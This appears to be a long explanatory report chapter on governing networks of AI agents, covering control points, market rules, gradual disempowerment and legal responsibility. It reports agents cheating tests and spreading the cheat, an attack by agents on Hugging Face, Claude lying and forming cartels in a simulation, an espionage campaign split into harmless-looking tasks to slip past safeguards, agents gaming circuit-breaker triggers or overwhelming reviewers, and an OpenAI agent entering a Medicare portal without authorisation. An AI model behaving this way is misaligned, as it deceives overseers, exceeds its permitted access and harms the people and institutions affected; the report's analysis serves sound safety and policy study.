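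Anderson also argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with a modest goal needs less help. This is speculative, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face stuck to the modest goal of passing their test.

### Can agents keep one another in check?

Defenders of the distributed picture can reply that a group also offers protection, because its members can catch one another's mistakes and one member's failure need not cause the others to fail. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect such benefits, including greater robustness, in their report.

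The second part of this reply depends on how different the agents are. Suppose a country's 100 insurers each use a fraud agent that breaks down one day in a hundred. If the breakdowns are independent, about one agent is down on a typical day and the other 99 insurers work as usual. If all the agents run on one model and break down together, nothing goes wrong for 99 days, and on the hundredth no insurer can check a claim. The average number of breakdowns is the same in both cases, but a simultaneous breakdown is much harder to recover from.

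There is good evidence that agents can catch one another's mistakes. In one of Vaid's experiments, the AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, even though it ran on the same model as the agents that cheated. Vaid stresses that 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheat still cheated, so rejecting it did not stop cheating from spreading. But the reviewer would presumably have rejected nearly all of the copied cheats too, so very little bad code would have got through, although the agents would have wasted a lot of work.

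Warnings from honest agents also helped, if they came early enough. In teams where one member had cheated and the file carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents still cheated.

Bad ideas may be easier to contain than bad shortcuts. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a six-agent programming team a belief and the aim of spreading it. Harmless beliefs, such as a passion for saving whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The belief that AI should dominate people spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding a brief warning about such ideas to the agents' instructions made the agents almost immune. Papadopoulos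 and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". However, somebody has to foresee the danger to write the warning, and a useful shortcut is probably more tempting to a programming agent than a cause unrelated to its work.

Agents that work in different ways can also notice different things. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects, sharing a forum and reviewing one another's findings. It compared them with separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look, so the larger total doesn't show that teamwork was more efficient. The group also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, so a company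 might want to use both methods.

Checking works best when the checker can see everything relevant and knows what counts as wrong. Vaid's reviewer could see the code and had a clear rule to apply. The agents that handled pieces of the espionage campaign could not see the rest of it. In the price experiment, the agents best placed to notice the collusion were the ones profiting from it. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack on Hugging Face.

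Developers can try to train agents to work together better, but fixing one failure may cause another. OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from an orchestrator contributed to the Hugging Face attack by making them more likely to defer to other agents. Anthropic had trained Claude to resist exploitation by other agents, and in a simulated business competition Claude then lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. This behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, for which Anthropic left out both that training and some business-specific training.

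## Where can people control a distributed system, and how might they lose control?

Somebody has to be able to stop AI agents, because better training won't prevent every failure between them. Whoever runs a single machine can switch it off, but in a network many people can each stop one part, and often nobody can stop the whole network.

### Who can say no?

The most capable models run on chips in data centres. Whoever controls those chips can stop the agents that depend on them, even without understanding what the agents do. Cloud companies can cut off a customer, and governments can restrict who buys or rents advanced chips. Agents built on smaller open-weight models can run on a laptop, which puts them beyond this kind of control.

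Earlier US rules limited shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use such chips remotely. The United States tightened its restrictions with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from getting round the limits by using data centres in third countries.

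According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a supplier to have a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of their top speed, these would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, a figure that regulators have used to identify the most powerful models.

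The rule counts "linked" data centres together, meaning sites that share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. This works well for training a large model, which needs thousands of chips in constant contact. But agents can cooperate by exchanging short messages, so a company could run agents on 700 chips in each of ten separate data centres. It is doubtful that the messages alone would make the sites linked. The rule is therefore probably better at stopping a rival from training one very large model than from running a large network of agents on existing models.

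Another gap is that the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, although it also covers later changes of use. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Chinese companies can also use Nvidia hardware in data centres in the US, which both the Trump and Biden administrations have allowed. Control over chips is also blunt. If a cloud company cut off the imaginary insurer, it would stop honest claims as well as fraudulent ones.

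Model developers can be more selective. They can refuse a request, ban a customer, withdraw a model or change how it behaves. Because so many businesses depend on three developers, one update can affect thousands of services. But a developer often sees only single requests, not the project they belong to. Hackers exploited this to get Claude agents to carry out an espionage campaign, by splitting it into tasks that looked harmless. A customer can also take a refused request to another developer, or use an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

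Platforms, such as agent marketplaces and payment networks, can refuse to list an agent, limit how often it acts or suspend its account. Payment networks are especially powerful because many frauds require moving money. Protocol maintainers have limited power. MCP is an open standard, so its maintainers can change the official rules for connecting an agent to a tool, but they can't stop two firms from connecting their systems another way.

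The organisation that deploys an agent usually knows most about the job. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a contractor who asks a company chatbot for flights to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, a blank departure airport field prompts the booking agent to stop and ask. A company can require such forms between its own agents, but its suppliers and customers must agree before it can require them from their agents.

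Individual users can switch companies, complain, go to court or deny an agent permission to spend money. Most of these powers help only after something has gone wrong, and only if the user knows whom to blame. The woman with the burst pipe never chose the fraud vendor and has probably never heard of it. Users can also weaken other people's controls. Reid and colleagues point out that consumers who run highly autonomous agents answer to no risk or compliance department, and that these agents are starting to appear as customers of ordinary businesses.

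### One authority, several or none

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, sort systems of agents by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Why one agent's owner might trust another agent | Insurance example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation | It comes from the same organisation | The insurer's own agents pass a claim along |
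| Federated | Several organisations, under an agreed framework | The framework binds its owner | Insurers and repair firms use agents in a shared marketplace |
| Open | No central authority | It has passed a check, or there is no trust | An unknown agent files a claim for a customer |

In the singular tier, one organisation can apply every control itself. In the federated tier it has to negotiate for some of them, and in the open tier it depends on public standards that may not exist yet. An organisation can also end up in a different tier from the one it planned for. For example, if an insurer designs its claims system for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the insurer no longer governs every agent in the system.

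The members of a federated human-machine system, in this report's sense, have agreed on interfaces but may not have agreed on much else, so the system doesn't necessarily have federated governance. For example, a standard format lets the insurer read the vendor's fraud score but doesn't give the insurer any right to inspect or stop the vendor's agent.

For now, few companies face the harder tiers on purpose. Reid and colleagues consulted banks, insurers, online marketplaces and startups in 2026 and found that they rarely connected agents by design, apart from coding tools that start their own helper agents. Most agents either did internal work that people could check or had narrow jobs with strict limits, such as extracting information from submitted documents. Often only one agent was active at a time. The consultation covered only some organisations and may have missed more adventurous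 ones, but it suggests there is still time to agree on rules.

### A market with rules for agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of rules for markets in which agents buy and sell services. Market design sets the terms on which agents deal with one another. Baseline agent safety requires each agent to show, before joining, that it can do things such as resist malicious instructions and stop when an authorised person orders it to. Monitoring is meant to catch problems the first two layers fail to prevent, and regulation adds legal liability, standards and international agreements.

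Several layers can do much better than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of four layers misses one dangerous event in ten. If the misses are independent, all four miss the same event with probability 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Now suppose that 2 per cent of dangerous events get past all four layers through a shared weakness, perhaps because the agents, the monitors and the regulator's tools run on the same model. Each layer can still miss one event in ten overall, but all four now miss about one in 50. Tomašev and colleagues make their case conditional on failures being largely uncorrelated, which is a demanding condition given how often today's models make the same mistakes.

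In the market design, each agent would have a permanent identity, a cryptographic key that nobody can forge. A central directory would connect the key to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner, and agents created by other agents would need identities too. If an agent sent the insurer 300 invoices for the same burst pipe, the insurer could identify its owner and the market could lock the agent out. An identity wouldn't prevent the first false invoice, but it would make it much harder for the owner to return under another name.

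Circuit breakers would slow or halt agents when their activity looked dangerous, as the exchange did when it paused trading for five seconds during the flash crash. They might be triggered by a sudden rise in transactions, or by one group of agents taking an unusual share of the computing power. They could start by raising fees or limiting requests from the fastest agents. In a serious case, they could pause all non-essential activity until somebody identified the cause.

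Agents could learn to stay just below a fixed trigger, so Tomašev and colleagues want the triggers to change and remain hidden, as in a financial audit. But this would make it harder for an honest company to find out why its agents had stopped, or to challenge the decision.

They also want owners to pay for the harm their agents do to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95 per cent redundant makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone, so its owner would pay a high fee. The owner of an agent that adds new, verifiable information would pay a low fee. The fee is hard to set because duplicate records are sometimes useful as backups.

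A tiny charge on every message could discourage agents from flooding one another with requests. In one run of Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117. At a tenth of a cent each, the requests would have cost $2,400, or about $20 per accepted job. The charge would discourage only agents whose owners had told them to keep costs down. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such charges also have risks.

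### What could defeat the four layers

Tomašev and colleagues would run the market in a sandbox, a controlled environment separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, with people checking important actions before they take effect outside. But they acknowledge what they call the leakage problem. Agents are valuable largely because they affect the outside world, and any channel that lets them do so could also let out something dangerous. For example, a payment agent needs a connection to a bank to settle a claim, but it could use that connection to steal money.

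People may also be unable to check enough of what the agents do. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each action can check 96 in an eight-hour day, so a market with a million important actions a day would need more than 10,000 reviewers. A highly capable group of agents might also manipulate the reviewers or deliberately overwhelm them. Weaker AI systems could do some of the checking, but Tomašev and colleagues think more research is needed on how safe that would be.

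They also worry that these defences could be captured. Somebody has to run the directory and the circuit breakers, and a powerful company, a government or the agents themselves could take them over, then disable them or use them as weapons. An authority that could shut any agent out of the economy would have some of the power of Bostrom's singleton, even though people had created that authority to keep a distributed system safe.

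Tomašev and colleagues still think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate transactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one model. That is plausible for agents that stay inside a regulated market. But many agents already work on the open internet, and safety checks would make the market's agents slower and more expensive than those outside. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let an agent charge more, which will work only if customers care enough about safety to pay the higher price.

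### Institutions made of roles

Evans and colleagues also want to govern agents through institutions, but they emphasize roles more than markets. Developers commonly align a model by training it to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", in which an agent's identity matters less than whether it can fill a defined role, just as a courtroom has the roles of judge, attorney and juror regardless of who fills them.

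In one of their examples, a labour department's AI audits a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination. In another, an AI in the judicial branch checks whether the executive branch's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Both examples follow the principle that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself.

In Vaid's experiments, the AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat by agents that ran on the same model, which is some evidence that roles matter. But a court also depends on who fills its roles. Human judges have reputations and careers to lose, whereas Reid and colleagues note that the threat of dismissal does not deter an agent. If the judge, attorneys and jury all ran on one model, they might share a bias that none of them would detect. The proposal looks stronger if different models fill the roles and people can remove models that do badly.

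### Do limits on single models fit a network?

Governments have often used training compute, the number of operations needed to train a model, to decide which models need extra rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export licences for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this requirement, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 chip rule formally removed the export category for weights. US export policy has moved away from models and towards the hardware they run on.

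Training compute is easy to define and a developer can estimate it in advance, but it is a poor measure of a network. A company could train twenty specialist models with 5 × 10²⁴ operations each. Together they would use 10²⁶, ten times the European threshold, but none would reach it alone. Training compute also doesn't account for what happens after training. The 1,000 agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in November had the same training compute as one agent, because they all ran on the same model.

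OpenAI's recent proposal has a similar weakness. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as a shared measure for such limits. Perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's leaders, called on AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

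Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December 2026 by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have similar losses but very different abilities, which supports his first objection. A developer might game the measure by making a model slightly worse at predicting the test text without reducing its useful abilities.

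Kaplan's objections would apply even if each model worked alone. In a network, perplexity also doesn't measure how many copies are running, what tools they have or how well an orchestrator divides the work. For example, giving an agent access to a bank account makes it more dangerous without changing its perplexity.

Limits on individual models would still restrict many networks of agents, because most networks use models from a few companies. But to measure how capable a network is, a regulator would have to test the whole network, including its tools and orchestrator, and test it again when its members changed.

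### Drexler's case that people will stay in charge

Drexler argues that leaders will have good reasons to keep the most important decisions for themselves, even if AI services are better at making them. Keeping people in control may therefore not depend on regulators alone.

Drexler distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. A missile defence system or a trading program has to react faster than a person can, so competition will push people to let AI control it. Strategic decisions leave more time and have higher stakes. Drexler argues that if AI systems can make excellent decisions, they can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose among them with little loss of speed. In an emergency, a leader could scan the options and make a quick, instinctive choice. People can also approve rapid responses in advance. For example, the United States has planned its nuclear strategy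 over decades, and that strategy allows for a very fast counterstrike.

Bounded services leave natural places for people to intervene. Drexler's example is a project to cure cancer. A single agent with that goal might steal resources or experiment on people against their will. In his alternative, separate systems would develop techniques, model biology and run experiments, while people decided what to fund and which trials to allow. He points out that law and regulation already require human oversight of medical research, so oversight is part of the task.

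Drexler is convincing about what leaders will want, but less so about how much their choices will matter. Whoever narrows a thousand possibilities to three options has already made most of the decision. Drexler thinks developers can build advisers that don't aim to have their advice accepted, but he concedes that competition may favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

Tactical decisions can also add up to a strategy. The insurer's directors may never let an AI system decide how generous the company should be. But if agents settle every claim under £50,000, how they interpret doubtful evidence largely determines how generous the company is, regardless of the directors' written strategy.

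### Losing influence without a takeover

Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged". In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control without force, and without any AI system trying to take it.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, but also because institutions need people's help. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This gives people leverage, because workers can strike and officials can refuse orders. If AI does most of this work, people may keep their formal rights but lose much of the leverage that makes institutions respect those rights.

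Oil-rich states are a partial precedent. A government funded by oil revenue depends less on taxes, and many political scientists think this makes it less accountable to its citizens. Norway, however, was a strong democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

Suppose one insurer keeps human adjusters, who cost £20 a claim, while a rival uses AI agents, which cost £2. On a million claims a year, the rival saves £18 million and can cut its prices. The first insurer has to do the same or lose customers. Customers start using agents to choose policies, and the regulator uses agents to read the growing number of files. Nobody wants people to lose influence, and each step may even improve the service. But after a few years, the insurer and the regulator may have hardly anyone who could run the system differently.

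Kulveit and colleagues argue that changes in the economy, culture and government would reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can lobby for laws that favour it. A government that gets most of its taxes from those companies has less reason to refuse, and AI-generated media could help make the arrangement seem normal.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told more extreme stories of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). "Multipolar" means that no single system is in charge. In his "production web", companies automate their work and management because those that do outcompete the rest. The companies increasingly trade with one another, and their boards and regulators can no longer follow what they are doing. People enjoy the cheap products but can't tell whether the system still serves them. Eventually the web uses up things people need to survive, such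 as drinking water and oxygen. Critch varies which jobs companies automate first because he thinks the outcome does not depend on any particular company or machine. If one company refused to take part, another would replace it.

Paul Christiano, who proposed the definition of takeoff based on economic growth, replied that the production web is mostly a failure to align AI systems with their owners. If an AI really served the company's shareholders, it would warn them that the company was helping to destroy what they needed to live, and help them do something about it.

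A warning isn't always enough, though. As with the overfished lake, each company may still gain by carrying on even when all of them know the danger. AI could help them negotiate and enforce a limit, which may be the best reason for optimism here, but only if enough of them are willing to accept one while they can still enforce it.

Another reply is that people without economic leverage often keep their political influence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies treat them very well because they vote. This is a serious objection to the idea that influence depends entirely on being useful. But pensioners live alongside workers, soldiers and officials who expect to grow old themselves, and no democracy has yet had to function when hardly anyone's work was needed.

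Slow adoption, as in hospitals and banks today, could also give people time to respond. But Kulveit and colleagues fear gradual change itself, and each step may look too minor to resist. Their mechanism is plausible, and parts of it have precedents. The claim that it would end in a permanent loss of control is much more speculative, because it assumes that people would fail at every stage to correct the trend.

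### The dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026, some AI industry leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. On 25 November, Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, both said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

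Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

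Amodei's distinction is close to Drexler's distinction between strategic and tactical decisions, and it has the same weakness. An AI system that drives a car doesn't govern anybody. But if AI systems also chose which job applicants to interview, which patients to see first and which claims to pay, together they would affect people's lives about as much as many laws do, even though each system would only be completing a task.

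The leaders were also arguing about a deliberate handover of control, but gradual disempowerment can happen without one. Altman, Wang and Amodei all say that people should stay in charge, but their businesses make money when customers delegate more work to AI.

### What could people measure?

A gradual loss of influence should be detectable before it becomes irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of human labour and ordinary capital. This would show how much institutions still depend on people's work, but not whether people could still change what those institutions do.

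The obvious measure of human control inside an organisation is how often people overrule an AI system, but this figure is hard to interpret by itself. An insurance adjuster who approves 99 per cent of recommendations may have an excellent system or may have stopped reading them. The insurer could find out by planting 100 wrong recommendations among the real ones. If the adjuster caught 60, the true detection rate would probably be between 50 and 70 per cent. Repeating the test every year would show whether people were losing the ability to spot mistakes.

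Organisations could also practise working without AI, as they hold fire drills. An insurer might switch off its AI claims agents for a day and record how many claims its staff could settle, how long the agents took to stop and whether any kept running at a supplier. If staff could settle a third of the usual number this year and a tenth next year, the directors would be less able in practice to say no, even if their formal authority hadn't changed.

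Google DeepMind could also publish an annual figure for the share of its code changes that need a person's help, which was about 88 per cent in October. A fall would show that people were doing less of the work. The company could test whether people can still redirect the work by asking staff to change the goal of a large project halfway through and recording how much of the agents' work changed.

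## Who is responsible when a distributed system does harm?

People who can stop an AI system may still do so too late, and somebody then has to answer for the damage. Responsibility can be causal, moral or legal. Causal responsibility is about what helped bring about the outcome. In the burst pipe case, the wrong clock on the woman's phone, the fraud score and the adjuster's decision all helped cause the refusal. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame, and the woman deserves none for her clock. Legal responsibility is about who must pay or face punishment. The insurer may owe her £4,000 because it promised to cover burst pipes, even if nobody there did anything blameworthy.

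### Many hands, gaps and crumple zones

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He preferred to ask whether each official contributed to the outcome and whether they had a good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known little, and blaming the whole organisation, because that lets each member off too easily.

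When a chain of companies causes harm, nearly everybody in it may have a good excuse. The fraud-detection vendor's engineers might assume that an adjuster will look into a surprising date, while the adjuster might assume that the vendor has already allowed for wrong clocks. Both assumptions are fairly reasonable, but if both are made, nobody checks the date. The manager who connected the two without asking who would check is probably the most to blame.

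We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a machine that learns can't fully predict what it will do, so some of its actions fall into a "responsibility gap", where no person had enough control to be fairly blamed. He was thinking mainly of machines that keep learning while in use. Most of today's models don't, but nobody wrote the rules they follow, so his point about prediction still applies.

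Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, noticed that when responsibility is unclear, people often blame the wrong person. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

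Some philosophers think that real responsibility gaps are rare, because somebody always chose to deploy the machine. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a gap would come from human decisions and not from the technology, since people can refuse to release a machine they don't understand well enough. On this view, a company that releases an unpredictable agent can be blamed for harm it didn't specifically foresee, just as a man who lets a half-trained dog off its lead can be blamed when the dog bites someone.

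The comparison works well for reckless deployments but is less convincing when the decision to deploy was a good one. Suppose that, after careful testing, a hospital adopts a diagnostic system that makes half as many mistakes as its doctors, and the system misses one patient's tumour. The hospital knew that some patients would suffer from the system's errors, but it seems wrong to blame the hospital for choosing the safer option. There may be nobody to blame, which was also true of many accidents before AI. John Danaher has argued that this leaves a "retribution gap", because people still want somebody to punish, and the nearest employee risks becoming a scapegoat.

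So there are probably some harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed, although fewer than Matthias suggested. Victims can still be compensated, because lawmakers can require somebody to pay without proof that anyone was malicious or careless.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

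The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's path. The software also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

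The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency action because false alarms had been making the cars brake. During that second the car travelled about 19 metres. It began to slow and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her at roughly 40 miles an hour.

Vasquez had been looking down for much of the trip. Police found that her phone was streaming a television talent show, though her lawyers later said she was only listening to it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react, and named her distraction as the probable cause.

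The NTSB also criticised Uber. Some months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in its cars, and it rarely checked whether the remaining one was paying attention. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation, that braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 cases. The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors.

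Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person charged, for negligent homicide in August 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

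Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits the way prosecutors divided the blame better than it fits Vasquez's own conduct, though many writers treat her as a perfect example. She had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and watching the road was her whole job. But Uber had designed a system that depended entirely on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving, and psychologists have long known that people do this badly. The engineers and managers who made that choice each had only partial information, and prosecutors had no simple charge to bring against them.

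### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, with no person controlling it, an OpenAI agent got into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then took both public and non-public data from Medicare's statistics portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

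| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, during a review of billions of test and training runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
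| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security weakness. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator have now heard about it. |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public. |

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened, and OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 days of that delay. It apparently didn't know about the breach for 54 of those days, which is a failure of monitoring. For the other 29, it knew but hadn't told the agency. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reports that Albanese complained to Sam Altman about both the delay and the use of a public mailbox.

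The direct harm was small. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, personal information or passwords. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation, and apologised. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee.

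It is doubtful that prosecutors could get a conviction for the Medicare attack. The lawyer Blaine Hattie explains why in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). A relevant Australian offence is unauthorised access to restricted data, which requires intention and knowledge. An AI agent has no legal personality, so in law it can't have either. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company or a person in it had both, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have directed or foreseen what the agent did. This problem in criminal law is very close to the responsibility gap that Matthias describes.

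The AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks Australia should prosecute anyway, because OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet. That would be a good argument for negligence, but it doesn't prove that anybody at OpenAI intended the agent to get into the portal.

It isn't certain that the agent broke in. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) found archived code showing that the portal directed visitors to an address that needed no password. In Australian law, "restricted data" means data behind some kind of access control, so if there was none, the charge could fail before a court considered intent. But according to OpenAI's email, the agent also read internal program files, created a small test file and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions. The agent's activity logs would probably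 settle the matter, but in late September neither OpenAI nor the government had released them.

If the portal was badly configured, Services Australia partly caused the breach. It is not necessarily equally to blame, since a person who takes papers from an unlocked office is still trespassing.

### Australia's proposed remedy

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in timing and method. It also faulted the government, whose procedures suited malicious attacks but were not designed for an incident like this one. It recommended that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time.

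In November the government accepted all the recommendations. It plans a new AI safety regulator that could impose financial penalties, but ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the government has not yet said what the penalties would be. Legislation should follow in 2027.

The most interesting proposal is a "failure to prevent" offence. Under the wording quoted in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit a crime if it developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken "reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Britain has used the same approach against bribery since 2011. A prosecutor wouldn't need to find anyone with a guilty mind, so Hattie's difficulty would largely disappear.

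The offence fits the Medicare case well because OpenAI built the model, ran the agent and gave it internet access. It would fit a federated system less well. If a small firm had connected OpenAI's model to the internet and removed its restrictions, OpenAI might have taken every reasonable step, and the firm that created the danger would not be the developer. Parliament could extend the offence to anyone who deploys an agent, but it would then have to decide what steps are reasonable for a firm that can't inspect the model it rents.

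### Ways to make somebody pay

Negligence law makes people pay for harm that they could have prevented by taking reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Omitting the precaution is careless if

B < P × L.

Suppose the insurer could phone each customer whose photographs carry a suspicious date, for £5 a call, and that one in 50 of these customers is honest. If the call would reveal the mistake, it prevents an expected loss of £80 (£4,000 ÷ 50). Skipping the call is therefore careless, and it would still be careless as long as more than one in 800 of these customers was honest.

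Courts can also divide responsibility, which criminal prosecutors in Arizona did not do. In August 2025 a Florida jury held a driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver, who was using Tesla's Autopilot, had reached for a dropped phone. Tesla's share, including punitive damages, was about $243 million. But the family had to obtain the car's data to make their case, and proving carelessness is much harder when five companies hold the evidence.

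Under strict product liability, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. This suits a brake that fails, but it is harder to say when a model is defective. A fraud-detection agent that is right 99 per cent of the time will still be wrong about thousands of people, yet it may be working as well as anyone could expect.

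Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employer took every care. This rule is hard to extend to AI agents because it normally requires an employee who did something wrong, though a firm that profits from an agent's work should arguably be liable for the harm it causes. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder sets several agents to work and then leaves them alone. One agent writes glowing forecasts for investors. If the forecasts turn out to be false, it is hard to say who committed fraud, because the founder may not have known and the law does not recognize an agent as knowing anything.

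Responsibility has been easier to assign in simple civil cases. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about refunds for people travelling to a funeral. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot's information was accurate. The case was easy partly because the customer dealt with the chatbot through a single company.

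Prosecutors have struggled before to hold a company responsible for harm that many people helped cause. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. An official inquiry blamed carelessness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case against it collapsed in 1990 because English law then required prosecutors to find one senior person who was guilty. Parliament changed this in 2007, and a British company can now be guilty of manslaughter because of how its senior management organised its activities. A similar rule in Arizona might have made it easier to charge Uber.

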